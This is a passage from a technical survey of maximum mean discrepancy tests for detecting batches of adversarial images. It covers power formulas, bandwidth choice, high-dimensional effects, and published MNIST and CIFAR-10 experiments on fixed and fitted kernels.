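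The size of *r* depends on how evenly the directions share the variance. If the λᵢ add up to 0.39 and one direction has all the variance, *r* is about 2.2 at the 0.05 level. If 100 directions share it equally, *r* is about 0.19, and the test can detect a much smaller signal. A defender does not know the λᵢ and therefore uses a permutation test. *A Martingale Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2025) avoids permutation by rearranging the estimate into a statistic that is approximately normal for clean data. This saves a lot of computation on large samples and loses only a little power.

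### Random error with an adversarial batch, and the power formula

When *P* and *Q* differ, the vector between the two sample averages is the true difference μ_P − μ_Q plus an error. Its squared length has three parts: the squared MMD, the squared error, and twice the inner product of the true difference with the error. The squared error is still of order 1/*n*, but the inner product is of order 1/√*n*, so it dominates in large samples. It is also an average of independent terms, which makes it approximately normal. The estimate therefore behaves like

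$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}^2_u\approx\mathrm{MMD}^2+\frac{s}{\sqrt n}\,Z,\qquad s=2\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}\,w(X)+\mathrm{Var}\,w(Y)},$$

where *Z* is standard normal, *X* is a clean input, *Y* is an input from the batch, and *w* = μ_P − μ_Q is the witness function before anyone scales it to norm 1. This expression for *s* follows from a variance formula in Wei, Jalali and Sutherland (2025), *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics*.

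The test rejects when the estimate exceeds *r*/*n*, so its power is the probability that *Z* exceeds √*n*(*r*/*n* − MMD²)/*s*. With Φ for the standard normal distribution function,

$$\text{power}\approx\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt n\,\mathrm{MMD}^2}{s}-\frac{r}{\sqrt n\,s}\right).$$

Gao and colleagues derive the same formula for adversarial batches, with an extra constant that multiplies *s* when the inputs depend on each other.

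In this example, MMD² = 0.01, *s* = 0.1 and *r* = 2. This MMD² is close to 0.009, the upper bound for CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255 and a bandwidth of 18. The last column of the table includes the squared error that the formula omits, assuming the error is normally distributed and as large as for a clean batch.

| Inputs on each side | Threshold *r*/*n* | Power by the formula | Power with the squared error included |
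|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| 200 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 500 | 0.004 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Power reaches one half when the threshold equals the signal, at *n* = *r*/MMD², for any value of *s*. For smaller *n*, the formula underestimates power, and at 50 inputs it even gives a value below the 0.05 false-alarm rate. The formula is therefore useful for seeing how power grows, but its exact values are unreliable for batches of a few dozen images.

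### What a good kernel maximises

As *n* grows, the first term of the formula takes over and the second fades. Liu and colleagues therefore choose the kernel that maximises MMD²/*s*, which they estimate on data kept apart from the test. In terms of the witness function *f* with norm 1, this criterion is

$$\frac{\mathrm{MMD}^2}{s}=\frac{\mathrm{E}f(X)-\mathrm{E}f(Y)}{2\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}f(X)+\mathrm{Var}f(Y)}},$$

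the gap between the average scores of clean and adversarial inputs, relative to how much the scores vary within each group. Maximising the MMD alone would not work. Multiplying a kernel by 100 multiplies the squared MMD by 100 and leaves every test decision unchanged.

The criterion ignores *r*, which matters with small batches. In the example above with 100 inputs, the first term of the formula is 1 and the second is 2. Suppose a second kernel has the same squared MMD, a slightly higher *s* of 0.125 and a much lower *r* of 0.5. It scores lower on the criterion, 0.08 against 0.10, but at 100 inputs the formula gives it a power of 0.66 against 0.16. Dividing the squared MMD by the clean-batch noise would have picked the second kernel. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2025) use the noise under the null hypothesis in the objective of *DUAL*, a method that combines several kernels. They point out that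 the variance of the estimate is of order 1/*n*² for clean data and 1/*n* otherwise, so no single rescaling suits both cases.

Wei and colleagues construct a case in which the distributions differ but *s* is zero. They expect excellent power there, because there is almost no noise to obscure the signal.

### Batches that are only partly adversarial

Suppose that a share *p* of the batch is adversarial and the rest is clean. The mean embedding of the batch is then (1 − *p*)μ_P + *p*μ_A, where μ_P and μ_A are the mean embeddings of the clean and adversarial inputs. Subtracting μ_P leaves *p*(μ_A − μ_P), so for every kernel and every attack, the MMD is multiplied by *p* and the squared MMD by *p*². If 20% of the batch is adversarial, the squared MMD is 1/25 of its value for a fully adversarial batch.

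The witness function shrinks by the same factor *p*, and *s* shrinks roughly with it. Putting both into the power formula shows that a diluted batch needs 1/*p*² times as many inputs for the same power. With the values from the example:

| Adversarial share | Squared MMD | Inputs on each side for power 0.5 | Adversarial inputs in the batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.01 | 200 | 200 |
| 50% | 0.0025 | 800 | 400 |
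| 20% | 0.0004 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| 10% | 0.0001 | 20,000 | 2,000 |

An attacker who mixes adversarial inputs with ordinary traffic therefore gets more of them through in total before the test is likely to detect them. When the perturbation budget is small, the squared MMD is also roughly proportional to the square of that budget, so halving the perturbations and using them in a fifth of the inputs reduces the squared MMD to about 1/100 of its original value.

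### A large reference set

A defender can often collect clean images easily, but must keep the batch small to raise the alarm in time. With *n* reference inputs and a batch of *m*, the noise in the test statistic on a clean batch is proportional to 1/*n* + 1/*m*. Growing the reference set from *n* = *m* to an unlimited size lowers this sum from 2/*m* to 1/*m*, so extra reference data can at most halve the noise. Reducing it further requires a larger batch.

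In the running example, the threshold for a batch of 100 is 0.02 with 100 reference inputs, 0.011 with 1,000 and 0.01 with an unlimited number. By the formula, power rises from 0.16 to 0.45 and then to 0.50, provided the witness function varies about equally on clean and adversarial inputs. Under the same condition, a batch of *m* with an unlimited reference set gives about the same power as 2*m* inputs on each side.

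Gretton and colleagues had proved the clean-batch result only for sample sizes that grow in proportion to each other. Wei and colleagues extend it to any ratio and adapt the fitting criterion to match. They measured the gain in power on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of 2,031 similar photographs, so the shift was natural, not an attack. They fitted deep kernels to 1,000 CIFAR-10.1 images and between 1,000 and 8,000 CIFAR-10 images. When they used equal numbers of images from the two datasets in each training step and in the test, power rose from 0.61 to 0.82 as the CIFAR-10 training set grew. When they used the full ratio in both, it rose from 0.67 to 0.999. Part of that improvement may come from the better-matched fitting.

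For smooth densities, *Minimax optimality of permutation tests* (2020) also finds that the smaller sample determines how the smallest detectable difference shrinks.

### Why consistency promises little

A test is consistent if, for any fixed *Q* that differs from *P*, its power tends to 1 as the samples grow. The MMD test with a characteristic kernel is consistent because the squared MMD between *P* and *Q* stays fixed while the threshold *r*/*n* falls to zero. But consistency does not guarantee high power at any particular sample size, because for every *n* some distributions have a squared MMD so far below *r*/*n* that the test flags them hardly more often than clean data.

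Consistency is defined for a fixed attack as *n* grows. In practice this is worse for a defender, because the attacker can choose how large the perturbations are and how many inputs to alter after the defender has settled on a batch size.

In the earlier CIFAR-10 illustration, where the shifts mostly cancelled across images, the squared MMD was about 0.00009. Power reaches one half at *r*/MMD² inputs per side, which is about 22,000 if *r* is 2 and about 2,000 if *r* is 0.19. Wei and colleagues similarly say that a Gaussian kernel on pixels will eventually find differences in the content of natural images, but needs "huge numbers of samples".

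### High dimension

Gretton and colleagues proved a bound on the error of an MMD estimate that does not depend on the number of dimensions. The power of the test can still depend on dimension, because the MMD itself may shrink as the dimension grows while the error bound stays the same. Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014), in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, argue that many readers took the bound to mean that power does not depend on dimension.

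A fair comparison has to keep the problem equally hard as dimensions are added. They propose holding the Kullback-Leibler divergence constant. This is the average amount of evidence, measured as a log-likelihood ratio, that one observation provides for telling the two distributions apart. For example, if two normal distributions have *d* independent coordinates of variance 1 and their means differ by 1 in the first coordinate only, the divergence is 0.5 for every *d*. Some earlier simulations shifted every coordinate instead, so the problem became easier as *d* grew and power did not appear to fall.

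For a Gaussian kernel with bandwidth σ, the squared MMD in this example is approximately

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2\approx\frac{1}{\sigma^2\,(1+2/\sigma^2)^{d/2+1}} .$$

If σ stays fixed, this falls exponentially with *d*. If σ grows like √*d*, as it does under the median heuristic, the value is about 0.37/*d*. In simulations by Reddi and colleagues, power fell with dimension at every bandwidth they tried from 1 to *d*, and the median heuristic did best.

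The clean-batch noise also shrinks with dimension, so the loss of power is milder than the loss of signal. In this example with σ = √*d*, the standard deviation of the estimate for clean data is about 1.04/(*n*√*d*). The signal-to-noise ratio therefore falls as 1/√*d*, and the test needs about 4.65√*d* inputs in each sample to reach a power of one half. That is 47 inputs in 100 dimensions and 258 in 3,072, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image. A test applied only to the relevant coordinate would need five or six in any dimension.

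A change in spread is far harder to detect. Suppose the means are equal but one coordinate has variance 4 instead of 1, another case that Reddi and colleagues study. The divergence is 0.81, so by that measure the distributions differ more than before. But with the same bandwidth, the squared MMD falls like 1/*d*² and the required sample grows like *d* to the power 1.5, from about 760 inputs per side in 100 dimensions to 117,000 in 3,072. Because the kernel is characteristic, the test can detect a change in spread, but it gives the change very little weight. Zhou and colleagues, in *USAD*, consider this a basic weakness of MMD for adversarial detection, because an attack can change the spread of a classifier's features without moving their average much. *A New Framework for Distance and Kernel-based Metrics in High Dimensions* (2019) describes a similar weakness in a related test of whether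 two variables are independent. In high dimension, that test has no useful power when the variables are related but their components are uncorrelated.

The median heuristic is not always a good choice. Reddi and colleagues also studied Laplace-distributed data with a Laplace kernel, which sums absolute differences over the coordinates. These distances grow like *d*, but they set the bandwidth to the median of Euclidean distances, which grow like √*d*. The squared MMD then fell exponentially in √*d*. With a bandwidth proportional to *d*, it again fell like 1/*d*.

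Larger images can be easier to protect than smaller ones. In the first example, the required sample size is proportional to √*d* divided by the squared length of the mean shift. If an attack changes every pixel by the full budget, in the same direction in every image, the squared length of the mean shift grows in proportion to *d*, so the required sample size falls as pixels are added. How much the perturbations cancel across images can therefore matter more than the number of pixels.

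### Bandwidth and the smallest detectable difference

Another way to see what a kernel misses is to split the difference between two distributions into ripples of different wavelengths. For a Gaussian kernel,

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\int g(\omega)\,\bigl|\Phi_P(\omega)-\Phi_Q(\omega)\bigr|^2\,d\omega ,$$

where Φ_P and Φ_Q are the Fourier transforms of the distributions, ω is a frequency, and *g* is a normal density with standard deviation 1/σ. A ripple whose wavelength is four bandwidths gets 29% of the weight of a very long one. At two bandwidths it gets 0.7%, and at one bandwidth about three parts in a billion. A fixed Gaussian kernel therefore gives fine differences almost no weight, however many inputs the defender collects.

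Minimax theory concerns the smallest separation at which some test of level α keeps its miss rate below a chosen limit for every pair of distributions at least that far apart. *Minimax Optimal Kernel Two-Sample Tests with Random Features* (2025) defines a test as minimax optimal if it achieves this at a separation of the same order as the smallest possible one. The smallest possible separation depends on how separation is measured and which distributions are allowed.

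Li and Yuan (2019), in *On the Optimality of Gaussian Kernel Based Nonparametric Tests against Smooth Alternatives*, measure it by the L2 distance, the square root of the integrated squared difference between the densities. They admit densities with smoothness β, roughly the number of derivatives that stay under control. For the simpler problem of comparing one sample with a known density, a fixed Gaussian kernel reliably detects differences only if they are much larger than *n*^(−1/4). In the two-sample problem, a Gaussian kernel whose bandwidth shrinks as the sample grows does as well as any test can:

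$$\sigma\propto n^{-2/(d+4\beta)},\qquad \text{smallest detectable difference}\propto n^{-2\beta/(d+4\beta)} .$$

Ignoring constants, which the theory does not supply, *n*^(−1/4) is 0.1 and the rate for the shrinking bandwidth is 0.017 in one dimension with β = 2 and 10,000 inputs. Smoother densities allow a wider bandwidth because they have less fine structure to detect.

In one simulation, Li and Yuan compared 200 draws from a standard normal distribution with 200 from a mixture. Half of the mixture was the same normal, and the other half was five narrow bumps with standard deviation 0.05. Power varied widely with the bandwidth.

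Because the smoothness β is unknown in practice, Li and Yuan take the largest standardised statistic over a range of bandwidths. This weakens the guarantee only by a factor involving log log *n*, which grows so slowly that it has little effect, but their proof requires β to be at least *d*/4.

Instead of shrinking the bandwidth, a test can reweight the components of the difference. The test in *Spectral Regularized Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2022) in effect divides each component by the weight the kernel gives it plus a small constant, so fine components count almost as much as coarse ones. The constant keeps the test from amplifying components that are only noise.

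For several years researchers analysed these two remedies separately, with different measures of separation. Hagrass and Sriperumbudur (2026), in *Regularization vs. Convolution in Kernel-Based Hypothesis Testing*, show that both serve to meet the same condition, which is that the regularising constant must lie below the kernel's weight at every frequency that matters for the difference. Shrinking the bandwidth raises the relative weight of high frequencies, while reducing the constant lowers the threshold those weights must exceed. For a Laplace kernel, whose weights fall off only polynomially, reducing the constant is enough, at least for data confined to a bounded set. The weights of a Gaussian kernel fall so fast that the constant would have to be too small to use with estimates from a sample, so their analysis still needs a shrinking bandwidth. They also prove that a test combining many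 bandwidths and constants is optimal for both measures of separation, up to a log log factor.

The plain MMD test with a fixed kernel is also minimax optimal when separation is measured by the MMD itself. The smallest detectable separation is then of order (*n* + *m*)^(−1/2), a result that Hagrass and Sriperumbudur credit to Kim and Schrab. *A Scalable Nystrom-Based Kernel Two-Sample Test with Permutations* (2025) gives a test that attains the same rate with less computation. This optimality does little to reassure a defender, because the MMD between two distributions that differ only at fine scales is close to zero.

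### Which assumptions images break

The rates for smooth densities are of almost no use for raw images. With *d* = 3,072 and β = 1, halving the smallest detectable difference would take 2^1538 times as many inputs. The recommended bandwidth would shrink by only 0.3% as the sample grew from 100 to 10,000. The adaptive test would need densities with smoothness 768 or more. Stored images have no densities, since each pixel takes one of 256 values, and photographs fill only a tiny part of the space of possible pixel arrays.

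The difference between the clean and adversarial distributions may not be smooth. Adding the same pattern to every image only shifts the distribution, so a smooth density stays smooth. But an attack that pushes neighbouring images in opposite directions creates differences on the scale of the perturbation, which a wide kernel suppresses.

The examples with independent coordinates also fit images poorly because neighbouring pixels are correlated. A few directions, such as overall brightness, account for much of the variation, which raises *r* compared with independent pixels. The figure of 258 inputs for 3,072 dimensions therefore illustrates how power scales but does not predict the batch size a defender needs.

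Repeated versions of one image make both the power formula and the permutation test unreliable. A batch of 500 inputs made up of four nearly identical versions of each of 125 images contains little more information than the 125 images alone. Consecutive video frames cause the same problem even without an attacker.

The *p*² law for mixed batches holds without these assumptions about smoothness, dimension or independence. The noise term 1/*n* + 1/*m* requires independent inputs, but not smooth densities or independent pixels.

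Minimax rates also describe the worst case over a huge class of differences, while a real attack has to change a particular classifier's output. A kernel that concentrates on such changes can do much better than the rates suggest. A Gaussian kernel on raw pixels cannot do this, because it treats all directions and regions of the input space alike. Liu and colleagues illustrate this limitation with two mixtures of nine clusters. The centres are the same in both, but the clusters are round in one mixture and stretched in varying directions in the other. No single bandwidth suits all nine clusters. A deep kernel can adapt to each one, and it had higher power in their simulations.

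## Experiments with a fixed Gaussian kernel on raw inputs

The first researchers to try kernel tests on adversarial examples used a Gaussian kernel on raw inputs, the choice with the least theoretical support for photographs. The first results, in 2017, were still good, and batches of 50 altered digits were often enough for detection. Later that year, a replication with a different attack detected nothing, even with 10,000 photographs. Differences in the size of the changes relative to the sampling noise explain much of the conflict.

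### Digits, malware and blood samples

*On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* used three datasets. MNIST consists of images of digits. DREBIN is a collection of 129,013 Android apps, 5,560 of them malicious, each described by 955 yes-or-no features. MicroRNA contains five measurements from each of 3,966 blood samples, 1,280 of them from breast cancer cases.

Two of the attacks were FGSM and JSMA. The third targeted linear support vector machines (SVMs), which separate classes with a flat boundary, and moved inputs perpendicular to that boundary. The fourth targeted decision trees, which classify inputs by testing one feature at a time, and changed only the features needed to send an input down another branch.

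Before running any test, Grosse and colleagues measured how far each change moved the MNIST images from the training data, averaging over random sets of 1,000 images. The last column gives the batch size that the test later needed.

| Change to the images | MMD | Energy distance | Images needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean test images) | 0.105 | 130.9 | – |
| Decision-tree attack, about 1 pixel | 0.100 | 130.7 | more than 500 |
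| JSMA, about 20 pixels | 0.140 | 137.6 | 100 |
| FGSM at 0.07 | 0.281 | 157.9 | – |
| SVM attack at 0.25 | 0.524 | 186.3 | 10 |
| FGSM at 0.275 | 0.603 | 214.0 | 50 |
| Mirror image | 0.306 | 135.0 | – |
| Gaussian blur | 1.021 | 128.5 | – |
| Subsampling | 2.159 | 102.7 | – |

The MMD values can be compared only with each other. The value for subsampling, 2.159, is higher than a Gaussian kernel allows even for the squared MMD, so it must be on some other scale. The paper does not state the bandwidth.

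The decision-tree attack gives an MMD indistinguishable from that of unchanged images. Blurring and subsampling change the MMD more than any attack does, and mirroring changes it more than FGSM at 0.07. The MMD depends on how much the pixels change, whether or not the change fools a classifier.

Grosse and colleagues used the biased MMD estimate with 10,000 resamplings, a level of 0.05, and equal numbers of clean and adversarial inputs. They called an attack "confidently detected" at a given sample size if the test rejected in all 200 repetitions. This is a strict standard, since a test with power below 98.5% has less than a 5% chance of meeting it. The test accepted clean batches about 95% of the time at every sample size, as it should at this level.

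| Data | FGSM | JSMA | SVM attack | Decision-tree attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 50 (ε = 0.275) | 100 (16 pixels) | 10 (ε = 0.25) | not at 500 (1 pixel) |
| DREBIN | 50 (ε = 0.6) | 50 (2 features) | 10 (ε = 0.25) | 50 (2 features) |
| MicroRNA | 50 (ε = 0.6) | 10 (3 features) | no test | 50 (1 feature) |

The only sizes that appear are 10, 50, 100 and 500, so "50" probably means somewhere between 11 and 50.

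Some of these detections are easy for reasons largely unrelated to kernels. FGSM and the SVM attack turn DREBIN's yes-or-no features into fractions, which no real app has. Grosse and colleagues point out that such inputs are easy to spot, and a one-line check on each app would catch them. In MicroRNA, JSMA changed three of the five measurements.

On MNIST, the attacks that changed the images least were the hardest to detect, and Grosse and colleagues draw the same conclusion from their results as a whole. The difficulty of detection does not follow the MMD exactly. The SVM attack had a lower MMD than FGSM at 0.275 but could be detected with a fifth as many images, perhaps because the test's power also depends on the random error of the MMD estimate.

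### Testing one class at a time

Grosse and colleagues also ran the test separately for each class, comparing sevens only with sevens, for example. They sorted the adversarial inputs in two ways, by the label of the original input and by the wrong label that the model assigned. On MNIST, one way of sorting reduced the batch size needed for JSMA from 100 to 50, and for the decision-tree attack from more than 500 to 50. The other changed neither figure. On DREBIN and MicroRNA, either way reduced the batch size needed for FGSM from 50 to 10.

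The paper reports in its results table that sorting by the original label works better, but in its text that sorting by the predicted label does. The text is more plausible, because images misclassified as sevens are really other digits and should look unlike genuine sevens however small the perturbation is. Sorting by the original label means comparing sevens with slightly altered sevens, so the test again has to detect a small perturbation.

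The predicted label is also the only one that a defender has. Using it has costs, though:

- The batch sizes apply to each class, so an attack spread evenly over ten classes needs ten batches of 50.
- Ten independent tests at a level of 0.05 raise at least one false alarm on clean data about 40% of the time, unless the defender lowers the level of each.
- The classifier has to be accurate. The decision tree labelled only 67.4% of MNIST digits correctly, so about a third of clean digits would land in the wrong group and could trigger the alarm themselves. Sorting the reference images by predicted label as well would avoid this.

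### A replication with smaller changes

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, repeated the test with the same MMD estimate and a permutation threshold. They replaced the original attacks with their own, which looks for the smallest change that makes the classifier output a chosen wrong label. Their classifiers were a convolutional network with 99.4% accuracy on MNIST and a deeper network with 91.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

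The test correctly accepted clean images, but it also accepted adversarial ones. The p-value stayed above 0.05 with 100 MNIST images and with as many as 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, the whole test set. Carlini and Wagner regarded the MMD as one of the most powerful tests available for high-dimensional data, and argued from its failure that statistical tests would need significant modification to detect adversarial examples.

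Carlini and Wagner's result is weaker evidence against the test than it may seem, because a p-value above 0.05 does not measure power and they give no rejection rates over repeated batches. A test with a power of 0.4 would miss adversarial batches more often than not and would fail a standard of 200 rejections out of 200, but it would still be of some use to a defender who can run it many times.

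The choice of clean images also matters, but they do not report it. The 10,000 attacked images took up the whole CIFAR-10 test set, so the clean sample was either training images or the originals of the attacked images. If it was the originals, the two samples matched image by image and differed only by the perturbations. Every reshuffle would then break up pairs and add differences in content, so the test statistic would tend to be larger after shuffling and the test would almost never reject. Grosse and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by drawing at random from 60,000 images, so an image and its altered copy were unlikely to appear in the same comparison.

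### Later runs on CIFAR-10

Gao and colleagues reran the fixed-kernel test in 2021, before proposing a new test. They attacked a network trained on CIFAR-10 with six methods, including FGSM, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack, at perturbation budgets from 6/255 to 20/255. They kept only images that the network had originally classified correctly, and tested sets of 500. The fixed Gaussian kernel again failed to detect the attacks. They attribute this to the kernel's limited ability to represent images, its untuned bandwidth, and dependence between adversarial inputs.

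Two broader studies of data shift found similar results. One, *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018), compared ways of detecting many kinds of change in MNIST and CIFAR-10, including FGSM applied to 10%, 50% or 100% of the images. Across all the changes, MMD on raw pixels detected 28% of cases with 100 images and 55% with 1,000. For the FGSM cases, MMD on the features of an untrained network detected 40% with 1,000 images, while separate one-dimensional tests on the classifier's output probabilities detected 83%.

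That study may have used a poor kernel. Rabanser and colleagues write it as exp(−distance²/σ) and set σ to the median distance rather than its square. With a median of 18, that corresponds to a bandwidth of 3 in the convention used here, and two images 18 apart would have a similarity of about 10⁻⁸. If the experiments followed the printed formula, the kernel was too narrow to compare typical photographs.

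Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, reproduced this benchmark to check their software for monitoring an online retailer's data. At 1,000 images, the detection rate of their MMD test on raw pixels was within 0.007 of the original. They also report the two image sets separately, and on CIFAR-10 the test detected one of the 15 FGSM cases (7%) at 1,000 images, about what false alarms alone would produce. In five of those cases only a tenth of the images were adversarial, so a low rate was to be expected, but the test also detected at most one of the cases in which every image was altered.

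The results must have been much better on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. When every image was adversarial, the median p-value over ten comparisons, five on each image set, was about 0.02. At least five of the ten p-values were about 0.02 or lower, and at most one of those can have come from CIFAR-10. Pullu and colleagues say FGSM is hard to detect because it exploits the classifier's decision boundary and leaves the distribution of each pixel nearly unchanged.

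### The size of the changes against the sampling noise

FGSM at 0.275 moves an MNIST image by up to 0.275 × √784 = 7.7 in L2 norm. Carlini and Wagner report a mean L2 change of 2.05 for their attack on an undefended MNIST classifier and 0.169 on CIFAR-10. The theoretical upper bound on the MMD is the mean change divided by the bandwidth, so these sizes limit how strong the signal can be.

The table uses assumed bandwidths of 10 for MNIST and 18 for CIFAR-10, roughly the distance between two typical images. Both numbers are illustrative, since none of these studies gives typical distances. The threshold is 2/*n* for *n* images in each sample, as in the earlier examples, but the true threshold could be several times lower.

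| Data and attack | Images per sample | L2 change | Upper limit on squared MMD | Threshold | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FGSM at 0.275 | 50 | up to 7.7 | 0.59 | 0.04 | detected |
| MNIST, JSMA | 100 | up to 4 | 0.16 | 0.02 | detected |
| MNIST, decision-tree attack | 500 | up to 1 | 0.01 | 0.004 | not detected |
| MNIST, Carlini-Wagner | 100 | 2.05 | 0.04 | 0.02 | not detected |
| CIFAR-10, six attacks | 500 | up to 1.3–4.3 | 0.005–0.06 | 0.004 | not detected |
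| CIFAR-10, Carlini-Wagner | 10,000 | 0.169 | 0.00009 | 0.0002 | not detected |

In the two experiments where the test succeeded, the upper limit is about 15 times the threshold in one and 8 times in the other. For the Carlini-Wagner attack on CIFAR-10, it is below the threshold. Two clean samples of 10,000 images would give a biased estimate of about 0.00008 on average, so the largest signal this attack could have produced is about the size of the noise. With twice the sample, the test would still have failed unless nearly all the perturbations had pushed the average feature vector in the same direction.

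A different bandwidth would scale these limits by the same factor for every attack on the same data, so the limit for FGSM at 0.275 on MNIST is 14 times the limit for the Carlini-Wagner attack at any bandwidth. The failure on MNIST with 100 images therefore does not contradict the success with 50.

Perturbation size does not fully explain why the test failed on the attacks of Gao and colleagues at 20/255. Those attacks could have produced a squared MMD of up to 0.06, about 15 times the threshold and, relative to the threshold, as large as the signal from FGSM on MNIST. The bandwidth was part of the problem, since a Gaussian kernel with a fitted bandwidth did much better in the same study. The perturbations may also have largely cancelled out across photographs, which happens less on MNIST.

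### MNIST's blank borders

MNIST digits sit in the middle of a black frame. According to Carlini and Wagner, each digit fills at most 24 × 24 pixels of a 28 × 28 image, which leaves 208 border pixels that are almost always exactly 0. They were examining another detector, which used principal component analysis, a method that finds the directions in which images vary most, when they found that adversarial digits stood out in the directions with the least variation. The last 74 of the 784 directions accounted for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance in clean images because they consisted almost entirely of border pixels, and the attack had put small positive values there. On CIFAR-10, which has no such frame, the same analysis showed no detectable difference between clean and adversarial images.

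Black pixels could help an MMD test too, because they can only become brighter. Suppose FGSM raises or lowers each pixel by 0.275 with equal probability, independently for every image, and the software then clips brightness to the range from 0 to 1. The average of a mid-grey pixel stays the same, but a black pixel brightens half the time and otherwise stays at 0, so its average rises by 0.14. Over 208 border pixels, the squared shift of the mean is about 3.9. With a bandwidth of 10 and images one bandwidth apart, the squared MMD is about 0.024, enough for a power of one half with roughly 80 images in each sample. The black background inside the border increases the shift further.

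Even an attack with no consistent pattern could therefore produce a detectable signal on MNIST, though it would produce almost none on mid-grey photographs. It is unknown how much of the 2017 success came from this effect, because Grosse and colleagues did not repeat the test on photographs or with the borders cropped.

The artefact helps a Gaussian kernel much less when the changes are small. Raising all 208 border pixels by 0.01 moves an image by only 0.14, compared with a typical distance of 10 between images. The detector based on principal components could pick up such changes because it measured separately the directions in which clean images hardly vary, whereas a Gaussian kernel on pixels adds up all squared differences with equal weight. This would explain how the Carlini-Wagner attack could leave traces on the borders and still pass the MMD test.

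Rabanser and colleagues found that MNIST's official training and test sets differ, most visibly in the digit 6, which leans slightly to the right in the training images. A one-dimensional test on the sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰. A defender who uses training digits as the reference set would therefore get alarms on clean test digits if the batches were large enough, but those that Grosse and colleagues used were too small to show this.

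### What carries over to other kernels

The positive results come from digits and tabular data, mostly with large perturbations. They show that a kernel test can work without examples of the attack, but not how many photographs a defender would need when perturbations are limited to 8/255. Carlini and Wagner advise against evaluating any defence on MNIST alone, and the comparison with CIFAR-10 supports their advice.

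The negative results cover only one kernel and do not show that clean and adversarial photographs have nearly the same distribution. If the Carlini-Wagner attack fooled the CIFAR-10 classifier on every image without changing the true labels, the error rate rose from 8.5% to 100%, so the total variation distance between the clean and adversarial distributions was at least 0.915. With a bandwidth of 18, the MMD between the same two distributions was at most 0.0094. Almost all of the difference was in aspects of the images to which this kernel gives hardly any weight.

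The runs with an unfitted kernel also don't show the best a Gaussian kernel on pixels can do. Carlini and Wagner, like Grosse and colleagues, report results for a single Gaussian kernel and don't give its bandwidth. Gao and colleagues also tried a fitted kernel, which clearly beat their fixed one. For small perturbations of photographs, the bound still limits the gain from any reasonable bandwidth.

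Researchers have since largely stopped applying these tests to raw pixels. According to Zhou and colleagues, existing MMD detectors compare features from the attacked classifier, typically from its second-to-last layer.

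## Experiments with a kernel fitted to the task

A defender can improve on a fixed Gaussian kernel by choosing its bandwidth from the data, or by comparing neural network features instead of pixels. The main options, from weakest to strongest, are a bandwidth set by a rule of thumb, a bandwidth chosen to maximise the test's estimated power, a kernel on features from a network trained for the test, and a kernel on the attacked classifier's features. In experiments so far, the choice of features has mattered far more than the choice of bandwidth.

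### The median heuristic

The median heuristic sets the bandwidth to the median distance between all pairs of inputs in the pooled reference set and batch. Two inputs at the median distance then have a similarity of 0.61, which lies between 1 for identical inputs and nearly 0 for unrelated ones. Reshuffling leaves the pool unchanged, so every permutation uses the same bandwidth and the permutation test keeps its false-alarm guarantee.

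Some authors in effect divide the median by √2, and this bandwidth gave the largest squared MMD in the idealised CIFAR-10 example. The median heuristic is a sensible default for a defender who knows nothing about the attack.

However, the result depends almost entirely on how images differ in content. If two CIFAR-10 images are 18 apart, adding a perturbation of length 1.74 (the maximum at 8/255) to one of them, at right angles to their difference, raises the distance to 18.08. A clean batch and an attacked one therefore get nearly the same bandwidth. On a classifier's features, the heuristic mostly measures how far apart the classes are, because with ten equally common classes 90% of pairs come from different classes.

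### A bandwidth that maximises estimated power

A better method is to select the bandwidth with the highest estimated MMD²/*s*, the ratio that determines power in large samples. Liu and colleagues credit this method to Sutherland and colleagues, who proposed it in 2017. Both groups found that maximising the MMD alone gave notably weaker tests.

The defender can't use the same inputs to choose the bandwidth and run the test. The bandwidth with the highest ratio ranks first partly by chance, so the statistic is too large, and a permutation test that keeps this bandwidth fixed would raise too many false alarms. Repeating the fit for every permutation would correct the problem, but 100 permutations would require fitting 101 kernels. Liu and colleagues instead split the data, fit the kernel on one part and run the test on the other. The kernel is then independent of the tested inputs, so the usual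 threshold is valid.

They also proved that, as the fitting sample grows, this procedure finds the best kernel in the chosen family. No earlier result guaranteed that a kernel fitted to one sample would work on another.

### A trained deep kernel

A Gaussian kernel on pixels has the same shape everywhere, whatever its bandwidth. Liu and colleagues avoid this limitation by applying a Gaussian kernel to features from a neural network and training the network to maximise the same ratio. This requires fitting hundreds of thousands of parameters instead of one.

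A related method, the classifier two-sample test (C2ST), trains a classifier on half of the data to tell the reference set from the batch, then checks on the other half whether the classifier does better than chance. Liu and colleagues show that this is almost a special case of an MMD test. If the classifier gives input *x* the score *f*(*x*), the MMD with kernel *f*(*x*)*f*(*y*) is |E*f*(*X*) − E*f*(*Y*)|, the absolute difference between the average scores of the two groups.

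A classifier test fixes *f* during training, whereas a deep kernel test fixes only the features and uses the second half of the data, the test data, to compute the witness function that separates the two groups. Liu and colleagues found that the deep kernel test had more power.

A third approach takes its features from a network trained for another purpose, such as ordinary image classification. Liu and colleagues warn that this works only if those features capture the difference between the two distributions, which is hard to know in advance. There is good reason to expect that they do for adversarial examples.

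### SAMMD: the attacked classifier's own features

Gao and colleagues use the features from the attacked classifier's second-to-last layer. The last layer is linear, so the score of class *a* is *w*ₐ·*g*(*x*) + *b*ₐ, where *g*(*x*) is the feature vector of image *x*. Suppose the correct class *a* leads class *b* by a margin *M*. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, an attack that puts *b* ahead must move the features by at least *M*/‖*w*ₐ − *w*_b‖, however small the change in the pixels.

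The test is called semantic-aware MMD (SAMMD), and its kernel has the same form as the deep kernel of Liu and colleagues:

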